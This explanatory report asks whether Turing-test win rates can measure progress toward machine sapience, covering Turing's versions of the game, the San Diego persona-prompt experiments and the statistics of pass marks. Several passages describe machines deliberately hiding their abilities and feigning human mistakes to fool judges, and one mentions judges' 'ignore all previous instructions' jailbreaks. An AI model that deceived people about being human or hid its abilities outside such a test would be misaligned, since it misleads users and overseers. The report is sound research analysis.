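# Can a conversational Turing test measure progress toward machine sapience?

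## Turing's imitation game and what a measure of progress must do

In the Turing test, a person converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a human being. The British mathematician and codebreaker Alan Turing (1912–1954) proposed it in 1950 under the name "imitation game". Philosophers have argued about it ever since, and many programmers have announced that their machines pass it. The philosopher Proudfoot notes in *The Turing Test* (2024) that the most recent to do so are the designers of large language models. These are programs, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5, that learn to produce language by training on very large amounts of text.

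Proudfoot also says that such announcements attract attention because, without some test, nobody can assess progress toward human-level machine intelligence. This report asks about progress toward sapience, the capacity to understand, reason and judge well, which differs from sentience, the capacity to have feelings or experiences. Turing wrote about thinking, so his game is much closer to a test of sapience than of sentience. He granted that consciousness was mysterious but doubted that anyone had to solve that mystery before answering his question.

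A purposive program, by contrast, chooses what it does in order to reach a goal. Turing expected these soon too, and described machines that would observe the results of their own behaviour and rewrite their programs "so as to achieve some purpose more effectively". A chess program is purposive because it picks its moves in order to win, but few people would say it understands much beyond the board.

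### The game of 1950

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but dropped it within a paragraph. He reasoned that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it. He thought this absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

The game is first played without a machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from a third person (C), whom Turing called the interrogator and later writers usually call the judge. The judge knows the other two only as X and Y, questions them, and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly. If asked about the length of his hair, he may claim that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the judge. Her best strategy is probably to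 tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman does not help, because the man can type the same thing.

Turing then asked, "What will happen when a machine takes the part of A in this game?" He also asked whether the judge would go wrong as often as before. He wrote that these questions replace the original one. The test compares two error rates, so the machine has to fool the judge as often as a human impostor does.

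It is less clear who plays opposite the machine, because Turing kept changing the players. The historian Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, finds four pairings in Turing's paper: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, and machine and man. Some readers have concluded that Turing wanted a computer that could impersonate a woman. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited Turing's writings, thinks this unlikely. In his introduction to the paper, he argues that the man-and-woman game provides a baseline error rate for scoring the game with the machine. Most later writers have settled on a simpler three-party test, in which a judge questions a human contestant and a machine contestant and must say which is which.

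The judge and the contestants communicate only in typed text, ideally by teleprinter. Turing wanted to draw "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities" of a person. The judge cannot see, touch or hear the contestants, so a machine is not at a disadvantage for lacking a face, just as a man is not at a disadvantage for being slower than an aeroplane. The judge can ask about almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the contestant declines, saying it never could write poetry, and a short chess problem, which it solves.

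The judge also asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds the contestant answers 105621. The correct total is 105721. Later in the paper, Turing explains why a machine might answer this way. Fast, faultless arithmetic would expose it, so a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes. This makes the game, even as first described, an awkward gauge of ability, because a contestant can improve its score by hiding something it does well.

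Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play the game well. He wrote that after five minutes of questioning, "an average interrogator will not have more than 70 per cent" chance of telling correctly which contestant is which. These computers would have a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits, some six thousand times the 165,000 he gave for the machine then running at Manchester. He also expected that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

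Researchers now usually invert the first figure and report a win rate, the share of three-party games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. Random guessing would give a win rate of 50%, and Turing's forecast amounts to a win rate of at least 30%. He did not make that forecast a rule for passing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that the percentage, the time limit and the number of exchanges are fixed in the prediction but adjustable in the test. Writers have nonetheless drawn several different pass marks from Turing's paper.

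### Chess in 1948 and a jury in 1952

Turing described a predecessor to the 1950 game in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory. He called it a little experiment with chess. Proudfoot reprints the passage in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* and complains that the literature almost always overlooks it. The experiment uses a "paper machine", a set of written rules that a person carries out by hand, because hardly anyone had access to a computer in 1948. One man operates the paper machine, and two others, both rather poor chess players, are the subjects. One subject sits in a separate room and plays against either the other subject or the paper machine, with only the moves passing between the rooms. Turing thought that this player "may find it quite difficult to tell which he is playing", and said that he had carried out a less tidy version of the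 experiment himself.

Turing described a third version of his test in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952), a discussion broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 14 and 23 January with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. He replaced the single judge with a jury, whose members "should not be expert about machines". They question one hidden contestant at a time, and to pass, the machine must fool a considerable proportion of them. Each jury has to judge quite a number of times, and sometimes the contestant is a real man. Otherwise, Turing said, the jurors could answer "machine" every time without proper thought.

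The 1952 version is a two-party test, in which the judge talks to a single contestant and must say whether it is human or machine. Turing had already mentioned the game with player B left out in his 1950 paper, where he compared it to the oral examination a teacher uses to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In the three-party test, the judge knows that exactly one contestant is a machine and can compare the two, whereas in the two-party test the judge can compare the contestant only with their own idea of how people talk.

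Newman also supposed in the broadcast that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing agreed: "at least 100 years, I should say." IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* uses this reply to correct the common belief that Turing expected a machine to pass around the year 2000. The two dates need not conflict. Turing's 1950 forecast for 2000 was about five minutes of questioning and a judge who is wrong three times in ten. Newman's question set no time limit or percentage, and it is natural to read it as being about a harder contest.

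### Definition, sign or criterion

Turing called the game a "criterion", and said on the radio: "I don't want to give a definition of thinking". Many commentators have nevertheless reported that he defined thinking as success in the game. Copeland adds that Turing admitted in his 1950 paper that a machine might fail the game despite doing something that deserves to be called thinking, because its thinking was so unlike a man's. If so, success is not a necessary condition for thinking, and a definition would have to give one. Copeland concludes that Turing offered success as a sufficient condition, meaning that a machine that plays well thinks.

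Proudfoot agrees that the game is not a definition. She draws on Turing's 1948 remark that the extent to which we regard something as intelligent is "determined as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself, and on his description of intelligence as an emotional concept. On her reading, whether a machine is intelligent depends in part on how people respond to it, so the judge's response is part of what the game tests. The philosopher James Moor instead treats success in the game as good but revisable evidence about the processes inside the machine. Proudfoot replies that if intelligence depends on the observer, there is no independent fact for the evidence to be about. But her case relies heavily on the 1948 sentence, which is about what people *regard* as intelligent, so a follower of Moor could accept it as a remark about the fallibility of judges.

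Gonçalves doubts that Turing meant anyone to run the game. He reads it as a thought experiment in which Turing varied the players to make his critics less certain that machines could not think. The lack of experimental detail, such as how many judges a sound result would need, supports this reading. His view is harder to reconcile with Turing's remark that the only really satisfactory support for his forecasts would come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves takes the remark as rhetoric, since Turing turns straight away to the research on learning machines that ought to come first. Even so, in the companion article *Passed the Turing Test*, Gonçalves (2024) accepts that the game has served as a criterion and a goal for the field since its early years.

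Turing did not propose the game as a scale of progress. All these readings are compatible with that point, and it matters more for measurement than their disagreement does. He anticipated the suggestion that someone should try the game at once, with a number of judges and statistics on how often they were right. He replied that he was asking "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well", not whether the computers of his day would. A single success would settle that question, and scores for the failures would not help answer it. On Copeland's reading, success is sufficient for thinking and failure shows nothing, so the game gives no grounds for ranking two machines that both fail. A measure of progress has to rank such machines for most of the time it is in use.

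Proudfoot lists a related objection among the standard ones, that the test is all-or-nothing, whereas researchers need to detect small steps. She answers that they can make the machine's task easier or harder by changing the human contestant, for example by choosing someone younger or less fluent. She says it is unknown whether a series of such adjustments would guide anyone from a simple chatbot to human-level intelligence.

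### Four demands on a measure

Turing did, however, provide a number, the share of judges who choose wrongly, and people have treated it as a scale whether or not he meant them to. A rise in that share from one year's program to the next would indicate progress only if the measure met the same four requirements as a thermometer.

The first is validity, which means that the test must measure what people say it measures. A thermometer in direct sunlight measures the temperature of its own heated glass, which is a poor guide to the temperature of the air. A judge in a Turing test directly reports on humanlikeness, or how closely a contestant's conversation matches what the judge expects of a person. Anyone who calls the score a measure of sapience has to show that humanlikeness and sapience rise together. Turing's botched sum is a small counterexample, because a machine that adds correctly but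 hides it becomes more humanlike without understanding any more.

The test must be reliable, meaning that it gives the same result when someone repeats it under the same conditions. In a Turing test, the conditions include the program, the time limit, the kind of people who serve as judges and contestants, and, for a language model, the persona prompt (written instructions telling the model what kind of person to play). If a second group of similar judges returns a very different win rate, the first figure depended partly on who happened to take part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that establishing even Turing's modest 70% would require a reasonably large number of trials. If Proudfoot is right about the role of people's responses, the choice of judges needs particular care, because using judges from a different population might make it a different test.

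Resolution is the smallest difference that a test can detect. A thermometer marked in whole degrees, for example, cannot distinguish 37.2 from 37.4. Chance limits the resolution of a win rate in a similar way. If two programs both score near 50%, each over 100 independent games, their win rates must differ by about 14 percentage points before one can say with confidence, by the usual statistical standard, that the programs differ at all. With 1,000 games each, the required difference falls to between four and five points. Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many games.

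Finally, a measure of progress must distinguish between levels of ability across the whole range it is meant to cover. A test is saturated when scores reach the top of its useful range and further improvement no longer registers. The three-party test starts to saturate around 50%, where judges can no longer tell the machine from the person. A program can score higher only by seeming more human than the people it plays against, and it is not obvious that this is progress toward anything. The test also separates weak programs poorly, because those that every judge spots within a minute all score close to zero, however much they differ in other ways.

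An instrument can meet some of these four demands and fail the rest. For example, a thermometer with its scale printed ten degrees too high is reliable and finely marked, but its readings are always wrong. A test that only has to certify that a threshold has been crossed needs good resolution only near that threshold. A measure of progress toward sapience has to work across the whole range, from programs that fool nobody to programs that fool everyone.

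## The machine contestant and the instructions it is given

When a language model plays the imitation game, the machine contestant consists of a model trained by a company and a prompt written by the experimenter. The model stays the same from game to game, but the prompt can make it answer like a patient tutor or a bored teenager. The win rate depends on both, so anyone who wants to use it to measure the model has to find out how much the prompt contributed.

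*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) offers good evidence on the effect of instructions, because it compares the same models with and without a persona. Jones and Bergen, both cognitive scientists, did the work at the University of California San Diego and posted a first version in March 2025. The version published in the journal PNAS in May 2026 adds an experiment with longer games.

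### A thousand games of five minutes

The judges and human contestants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the university, who took part for course credit, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. The undergraduates were about 21 on average and the Prolific workers about 39. Jones and Bergen preregistered the experiments, meaning they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data.

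Each participant completed eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human contestant. The judge saw two conversations side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and sent the first message in each. Messages could be up to 300 characters long. After five minutes, or sooner if they had made up their mind, the judge chose which contestant they thought was human, rated their confidence and wrote a reason. Participants got no feedback between rounds. The analysis covers 1,023 games. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes, with eight messages in each conversation, so a typical judge decided after about four replies from each contestant.

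OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, both recent models at the time, each played some games with a persona prompt and some without. The other two machine contestants, GPT-4o and ELIZA, played without a persona and served as baselines. GPT-4o was an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA is a chatbot from the 1960s that produces its replies from hand-written rules. ELIZA also served as a check on the experiment, because judges who could not identify it as a machine would be unlikely to identify the others. The software delayed every machine's messages according to their length, so that instant replies would not give the machine away.

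These are the win rates that Jones and Bergen found:

| Machine contestant | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

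With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 beat the human contestant nearly three times in four, and its win rate was significantly above 50% among both Prolific workers and undergraduates. LLaMa's was significantly above 50% among the Prolific workers but not significantly different from 50% among the undergraduates. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges do no better than chance at picking the human, so both models passed with the persona prompt. In earlier three-party tests, judges had picked out older language models more than 90% of the time.

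Without the persona, the Prolific workers were not significantly better than chance at telling LLaMa or GPT-4.5 from a person, but the undergraduates were. The Prolific figures come from only 70 games for LLaMa and 76 for GPT-4.5, too few to rule out a real difference from chance.

Every machine contestant did worse with the undergraduate judges, by 6 to 21 percentage points. These judges were talking to fellow students and could ask about the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. Jones and Bergen suggest that this common ground helped the judges. Still, the undergraduates picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a fellow student more than two-thirds of the time.

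### What the persona prompt adds

Even the prompt without a persona told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It included a description of the game's interface, news from after the model's training and the instructions that the human contestants had received. It also included facts that participants could be expected to know, such as how much the Prolific study paid or which psychology courses were running that term.

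The persona prompt also told the model to act as an introverted young person, about 19, who knew a lot about internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona by testing five prompts on seven language models in an exploratory study. For the main experiment, they kept the best prompt and the two best models.

Such a character would help disguise a chatbot, which usually writes polite, complete and correctly punctuated replies and will answer a question about almost anything. An introvert has a reason to give short replies and volunteer little, slang makes the prose look less like a chatbot's, and an interrogator wouldn't expect a 19-year-old to know much about a subject like medieval law. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the study, Bergen said that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that displays of knowledge had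 little to do with it. The trick is older than language models. The makers of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that made headlines in 2014, presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine.

This explanation is still partly guesswork. Jones and Bergen did not vary the character's traits one at a time, so their data cannot separate the effects of slang, introversion and age. They say future work should investigate which features of a prompt matter.

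An earlier experiment suggests that a persona can help a weaker model. GPT-4o scored 21% in the three-party test without a persona. Jones, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2025) gave it one in a two-party test with undergraduates, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. Judges took it for a person 77% of the time, compared with 71% for real people. Part of the gap between 21% and 77% probably comes from the change of format.

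### What the judges asked

Turing imagined a judge who would ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move, but the judges in San Diego mostly chatted. Jones and Bergen sorted the games by the judge's approach, allowing more than one per game. Judges made small talk about daily life or work in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked outright whether the contestant was human in 19%, and in 13% they tested whether it knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the layout of the screen. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

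Judges were most often right when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words or random keystrokes, or when they tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its prompt, such as telling it to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges used these approaches, however, and Jones and Bergen point out that those who did may have been better judges. Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least useful. A model can imitate answers about human experiences because its training text is full of people describing what it is like to be in love or to feel the wind on their face.

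The undergraduates asked more questions about logic and mathematics, while the Prolific workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the contestant to say something taboo. This difference cannot fully explain the undergraduates' higher accuracy, because they were more accurate than the Prolific workers with every approach except one.

A judge who asks a harder question can find a weakness that small talk about someone's weekend would not reveal. In a forum discussion of the first version of the paper *Large language models pass the Turing test*, a commenter described playing the judge on the researchers' public website. He asked both contestants how many words were in his question. The machine answered eight, and repeated that answer when he asked if it was sure. The human correctly answered nine and seemed puzzled to be asked twice. The commenter did not know which model he was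 talking to, and newer models may well count correctly.

Judges mostly explained their verdicts by how the contestants conversed. The largest share of reasons, 27%, concerned linguistic style, such as a typo or a more human choice of words. Another 23% concerned the flow of the conversation, such as one contestant repeatedly avoiding questions. Many judges reported only a gut feeling. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, had similarly found that judges in a public online test relied mainly on style (35%) and on social and emotional traits (27%).

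Judges were correct more often when they gave one of two kinds of reason than when they gave others. The first was how the contestant handled questions, such as always answering with another question. The second was that the contestant did not know something the judge thought any AI would know, which the judge took as a sign that it was human. To pass, a model therefore has to feign ignorance of the right things.

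### Fifteen minutes and a newer model

For the longer experiment, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 new participants from Prolific, who played 396 games. Judges could no longer stop early, so every game ran the full fifteen minutes. Conversations were nearly three times as long, with a median of 22 messages each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

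GPT-5 had a win rate of 59%, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models passed again by the researchers' earlier rule. GPT-5's win rate was only just significantly above 50%, and LLaMa's was not significantly above 50%.

These win rates are a poor measure of progress, because they provide almost no evidence about whether GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5. Among Prolific workers, GPT-4.5 had scored 76%, and GPT-5, which replaced it, scored 16 points lower. The longer games may explain some of the drop, since LLaMa's win rate also fell, from 65% to 56%, with the same model and prompt. Chance may explain more, since each figure comes from about 150 games. The prompt may also have contributed, because Jones and Bergen had picked it for working well with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, and nobody had tuned it for GPT-5. The experiment changed both the model and the time limit, so it cannot show which of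 them mattered.

### Whose 37 points?

The persona prompt, a character description written by a person, raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% with no change to the model. One could therefore credit either GPT-4.5 or the two cognitive scientists who used it with passing the Turing test.

Jones and Bergen defend the first description. They argue that every AI system needs some programming or instruction, and that ELIZA's behaviour also comes from rules that a person wrote. A language model with no prompt would fail for the trivial reason that its replies would reveal that it was an AI. They add that developers could train the same behaviour into a model instead of using a persona prompt, and that this would not change the conclusion in any important way.

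These are good replies to someone who says that no machine has passed. Turing's forecast was about computers programmed to play the game, and he set no limit on how much the programmers could help. But the comparison with ELIZA is less helpful if the score is meant as evidence of understanding. When ELIZA says something apt, most people credit the person who wrote its rules. Moving the persona from the prompt into the training would not solve this problem, since someone would still have had to work out which character a judge would find convincing.

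The models did that last task badly. The shorter prompt had told them what the game was, what they had to achieve and what the human contestants knew. A person in that position might have thought about what gives chatbots away and adjusted. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that the failure is significant, and that even very capable models could not easily infer which behaviour would look human. In UC San Diego's account, Bergen similarly said that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to figure out what that takes. Working out what another person expects is closer to sapience than using slang is, and in these experiments people did much of it for the model. A more direct test is to let the model write its own prompt, as researchers in Finland have done.

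A contestant's win rate also depends on the model that receives the prompt. The same character description added 37 points to GPT-4.5's win rate but only 18 to LLaMa's, and the two models ended up with different win rates. ELIZA could not have used the prompt at all, since its rules do not allow it to follow a description of a character. Staying in character while a stranger asks whatever they like takes considerable command of language, and GPT-4.5 evidently did it better than LLaMa.

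The prompt's effect on scores makes it hard to rank models. Without the persona, LLaMa was two points ahead of GPT-4.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With it, GPT-4.5 was 17 points ahead. The prompt determined whether the test could detect a difference between them. A researcher who gives every model the same prompt partly measures which model the prompt suits. Searching for the best prompt for each model avoids that problem, but then the score also reflects how long the researcher searched. The exploratory study included only five prompts, so 73% is better understood as GPT-4.5's score with one good prompt than as its maximum.

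### Marcus's objections

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, took the persona as a sign that little had changed since Goostman. The model had needed coaching, he wrote, and success was "still in no small part about the tricks". He also thought the researchers had set the bar too low, because fooling ordinary people for a few minutes is much easier than fooling a trained judge for hours. He credited the philosopher Toby Ord with quickly pointing out that the fine print made the paper less convincing. His main complaint was that the test measures human gullibility.

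Marcus overstates one piece of evidence when he writes that ChatGPT lost to ELIZA without the persona. GPT-4o did score lower, at 21% to ELIZA's 23%, but a two-point gap is far too small to establish a difference. GPT-4.5 without a persona scored 36%, but it still did poorly for a program some sixty years newer than ELIZA, since its lead was not statistically significant in either group of participants.

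The fifteen-minute games partly address the complaint about time, though they are still far shorter than a test lasting hours. The evidence on training is indirect. Participants who said they knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not reliably better judges in any of the three experiments. But knowing about chatbots is different from practising how to catch them, and Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts, paying judges for correct answers and letting them practise with feedback.

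Gullibility affects the three-party test differently than Marcus's objection implies. A judge who believes everything will call every machine human when talking to one contestant, but when talking to two must still choose between them, and will be right about half the time. Gullibility therefore pushes the win rate towards 50%, so it cannot explain why judges picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human 73% of the time. It is a bigger concern for LLaMa's 56%, because a machine that scores around 50% counts as having passed.

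ELIZA's results reduce that worry but don't remove it. If judges had been guessing throughout, ELIZA would have scored around 50% too, but it scored 23%. That is still high for such a simple program. If ELIZA won only when a judge was guessing, then judges were guessing in nearly half of its games. But Jones and Bergen looked at the conversations and found that many judges chose ELIZA because it did not behave like the AI they were used to. One judge wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

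### A test of humanlikeness

That judge was comparing ELIZA with an idea of how an AI behaves. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test is best understood as measuring humanlikeness rather than directly measuring intelligence. A contestant can score well by behaving as the judge expects a person to, or simply by not behaving as the judge expects a machine to.

A machine can seem more human than a human because the test measures how well a contestant matches what the judge expects of a person. If it measured how closely a contestant resembled real people, nothing could do better than a real person. People differ in how well they match a judge's expectations, so if two of them played against each other, one might well win more often. GPT-4.5 played a character chosen because judges found it convincing, whereas the human contestants played as themselves. Jones and Bergen remark that people might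 have done as well as the model if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

They do not accept that the models passed on superficial tricks alone. They argue that a machine in the three-party test has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets, so it might fail for superficial reasons but could not pass for them. The claim that it could not pass for superficial reasons is too strong. When both contestants chat competently and the judge decides on style, the one with the better style wins, and style was enough in that game. The argument does show that a machine needs a good deal of competence before style can make the difference. GPT-4.5 had to keep up with whatever the judge brought up, which ELIZA could not do.

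Ability helps a machine up to a point, but then it can become a handicap, as arithmetic was for Turing's imaginary machine. The judges in San Diego rarely asked intellectual questions, and when they took ignorance as a sign of humanity, they were usually right. Jones and Bergen suggest that computers have become so good at logic and numbers that people now see social intelligence as harder for a machine to imitate. Jones and Bergen still consider the test useful as one kind of evidence about intelligence, because a judge can ask about anything and follow up on a weak answer, which a fixed list of exam questions does not allow.

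If a program's score depends on what judges expect, it may change when their expectations do, even if the program stays the same. ELIZA is the only contestant that has been around long enough to check. It scored 22% in the 2023 online test, 22% in the later two-party test, and 23% and 17% in the three-party experiments. These scores are fairly steady, although the change of format makes them hard to compare. ELIZA may be a poor guide to how language models' scores will change, though, because hardly anyone now expects an AI to sound like it. The introverted 19-year-old persona is more vulnerable to changing expectations, since it works only as long as judges do not associate it with a machine.

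## The scoring rule, the time limit and the comparison with people

Whether a win rate counts as a pass depends on the pass mark, and researchers have not agreed on one. In the San Diego experiments, GPT-4.5 without its persona won 36% of its games. That is a pass if a machine has to fool 30% of judges, but a fail if judges must do no better than chance.

### Three pass marks

The 30% mark comes from Turing's forecast for the end of the twentieth century. The organisers of a 2014 contest relied on it when they announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed by fooling 33% of the judges. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that the organisers mistook a prediction for a scoring rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the trial was too small to show how an average judge would do. Even in a large trial, 30% would be an odd pass mark,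 because a judge who is right seven times in ten can usually tell the machine from the person.

The 50% mark has a clearer rationale, since guessing gives 50% in a three-party test. This does not apply to the two-party test, where a judge can call everyone human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people human 67% of the time. A machine indistinguishable from those people would also have scored about 67%, so GPT-4 passed the 50% mark but fell 13 points short of the human score. The paper accordingly says that a machine has passed only "on some interpretations".

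Turing's own standard was the judge's error rate in the man-and-woman game. On Copeland's reading, which Temtsin and colleagues follow, an experimenter has to run both that game and the machine's game and compare the judges' errors. This rule is attractive because it compares the machine with a human who is also pretending, but it makes the pass mark depend on how well the men pretend. If the men fool only 20% of judges, a machine can pass even though judges identify it correctly 80% of the time. But if the men fool 60%, a machine that judges cannot tell from a person will fail, because it will win only half its games.

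### How many games it takes

The win rate in an experiment is an estimate of how often the machine would win over many more games. If the true win rate is p and the experimenter runs n independent games, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1−p)/n). The estimate will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. With p at 50% and 37 games, the standard error is √(0.25/37), or 0.082, which gives a margin of 16 percentage points either way. GPT-4.5 played 254 games with its persona, which reduces the margin to 6 points. Its win rate of 73% is therefore far above what guessing would be likely to produce.

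Small differences from 50% are much harder to detect. If judges are right 55% of the time, an experiment needs roughly 780 games, three times as many as GPT-4.5 played, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power). If they are right 60% of the time, about 190 games are enough, and at 70%, fewer than 50.

This is a problem for the 50% mark, because researchers usually pass the machine unless judges did significantly better than chance. Passing is therefore easier in a smaller experiment. In a test of ten games, judges could catch the machine eight times and the result would still not be significant at the usual 5% level, since judges who were guessing would do at least that well 5.5% of the time. The machine would pass with a win rate of 20%, which is below even the 30% mark.

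Jones and Bergen acknowledge that their criterion requires confirming a null result, because it treats the absence of a detectable difference as a finding. LLaMa's pass among the undergraduates shows why this is a problem. It won 49 of 108 games, or 45%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. That result is consistent with judges being unable to tell it from a person, but also with judges correctly identifying it as the machine 64% of the time.

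ELIZA's low scores partly address this problem by showing that most judges were not simply guessing. But catching a program as crude as ELIZA takes little skill, and judges who can do it might still miss a subtle difference that more games or better questions would reveal. A control program that was almost good enough to pass would be a more demanding check.

Another remedy is to require a win rate significantly above 50%. GPT-4.5 achieved this with its persona, so its pass does not depend on a null result. But this requirement may be too strict for a machine that is only supposed to be indistinguishable from people. An experimenter could instead decide beforehand that a difference of less than 5 points from 50% is too small to matter, and pass the machine only if the data rule out a larger one. A machine with a true win rate of 50% would need about 860 games to have an 80% chance of passing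 this test.

### Ten games with ChatGPT-4

In 2025 Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría published a three-party test with ten games of seven minutes each. Judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of them, and he concluded that it had failed. The judges said they had recognised the machine because its answers were more intelligent than the person's.

Temtsin and colleagues report his conclusion as a 0.98% probability that ChatGPT-4 would pass the Turing test. That figure is actually the probability that judges who were guessing would be right in exactly nine of ten games. Ten guesses can produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely sequences of right and wrong verdicts. Ten of those sequences contain exactly nine right verdicts, and 10/1,024 is 0.98%. This cannot also be the probability that the model passes, because the calculation assumes that judges cannot tell the model from a person. Calculating the probability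 of a pass would require a pass mark and some idea, before the games began, of how good the model was likely to be.

A standard significance test would also count the one sequence in which the judges are right all ten times, which raises the figure to 11/1,024, or 1.07%. Guessing remains a poor explanation of the result. The ten games are weaker evidence on whether ChatGPT-4 could reach the 30% mark. A machine that fools 30% of judges would be caught in at least nine of ten games about 15% of the time, so ChatGPT-4 might have been that good and been unlucky.

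Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputes the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails the test. Temtsin and colleagues cite him when they object that the study had low statistical power because it used only ten games. But low power is mainly a reason to distrust a study that finds no difference, and this one found a large difference. Ten games are too few to show how large it is, since the 95% interval for the judges' accuracy runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Temtsin and colleagues also complain that the study does not specify whether the judge talked to both contestants at once or whether the participants were in a controlled environment, and that it gives no reason for choosing seven minutes.

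### Thirty-seven games without a time limit

Temtsin and colleagues, who include Proudfoot, tried to follow Turing's instructions more closely than anyone had before. They recruited participants at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, New Zealand, and ran both of Turing's games, the man-and-woman game and the one with a machine, without a time limit. GPT-4-Turbo was the machine contestant. They ran 42 trials of each game and dropped ten in total, two because of problems with OpenAI's servers and eight because participants had misunderstood their roles, which left 37 of each and 185 participants. Nobody took part more than once, so the games were independent of one another, unlike repeated rounds with the same people.

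The researchers kept computer scientists and philosophers out of the computer game, in keeping with Turing's 1952 rule about juries, and kept people with expertise in psychology out of the man-and-woman game. The judge sat in a separate room with two laptops, one for each contestant, and practised on a dummy chatbot before the game. After deciding, the judge labelled one laptop "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN" with sticky notes, then moved a chess piece in front of a camera to summon the experimenter.

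Judges identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games (97%) but the man in only 16 (43%). (One sentence in the results swaps these counts, but the abstract and the statistical tables match the counts given here.) The men therefore fooled the judge 21 times, and GPT-4-Turbo did so once. GPT-4-Turbo fails under all three rules, and the gap is much too large to be due to chance.

The man-and-woman game took a mean of 24 minutes, compared with 14 for the computer game. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that it may be a harder task, or that the judges may have enjoyed it more.

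The game with the men gives an imprecise pass mark. The 95% interval for the judges' accuracy runs from 28% to 59%, so the men might fool judges between 41% and 72% of the time. Because this range includes 50%, the researchers say they have no statistical reason to prefer Turing's comparison to the simpler 50% mark, but they still recommend it because it is closer to his idea. With 37 games of each kind, the two error rates have to differ by about 23 percentage points before anyone can be confident that they differ at all. The experiment was large enough to judge GPT-4-Turbo, but it would have been too small to give a clear result for a machine that scored near 50%.

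### Do longer games help the judge?

Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims of a pass are premature, and they suggest that shorter time limits may explain other researchers' positive results. They point out that the judge in a three-party test has to divide five minutes between two conversations. People under time pressure tend to use simpler strategies, and a chatbot can use up the time by writing long replies. Their own judges had no time limit and nearly always took more than five minutes over the computer game, and about two in five took more than fourteen.

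But their data do not show that the extra time helped. After they controlled for which game a judge was playing, the length of the game did not predict whether the judge was right. Only four of the games ended within five minutes, and judges were right in all four. This is weak evidence against their explanation, because judges made only one mistake in the entire computer game, so there were almost no errors for game length to explain. The judges also chose when to stop. A judge who spots the machine at once will finish early, while a puzzled judge will carry on, which could hide a real benefit of more time.

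The model's age is a simpler explanation for its poor result. OpenAI released GPT-4-Turbo in November 2023, before either of the models that passed the five-minute test in San Diego. Judges there identified even the newer GPT-4o as the machine 79% of the time within five minutes when it had no persona, so a model of that generation could lose badly with or without a time limit. Temtsin and colleagues call GPT-4-Turbo state of the art and think their result may generalise to other language models, but the model was several generations old by the time they revised the paper in August 2026.

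The prompt probably hurt GPT-4-Turbo as well. Temtsin and colleagues told the model to be a student at the University of Canterbury, to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences" and to make frequent grammatical errors. Formal prose full of mistakes is a strange way for a student to chat, and almost the opposite of the slang that Jones and Bergen used. Temtsin and colleagues also told the model to delay each answer, but a language model cannot control when software displays its text. If the replies appeared instantly, their speed alone could have revealed that they came from a machine. The study used a single prompt, so GPT-4-Turbo might have done better with another.

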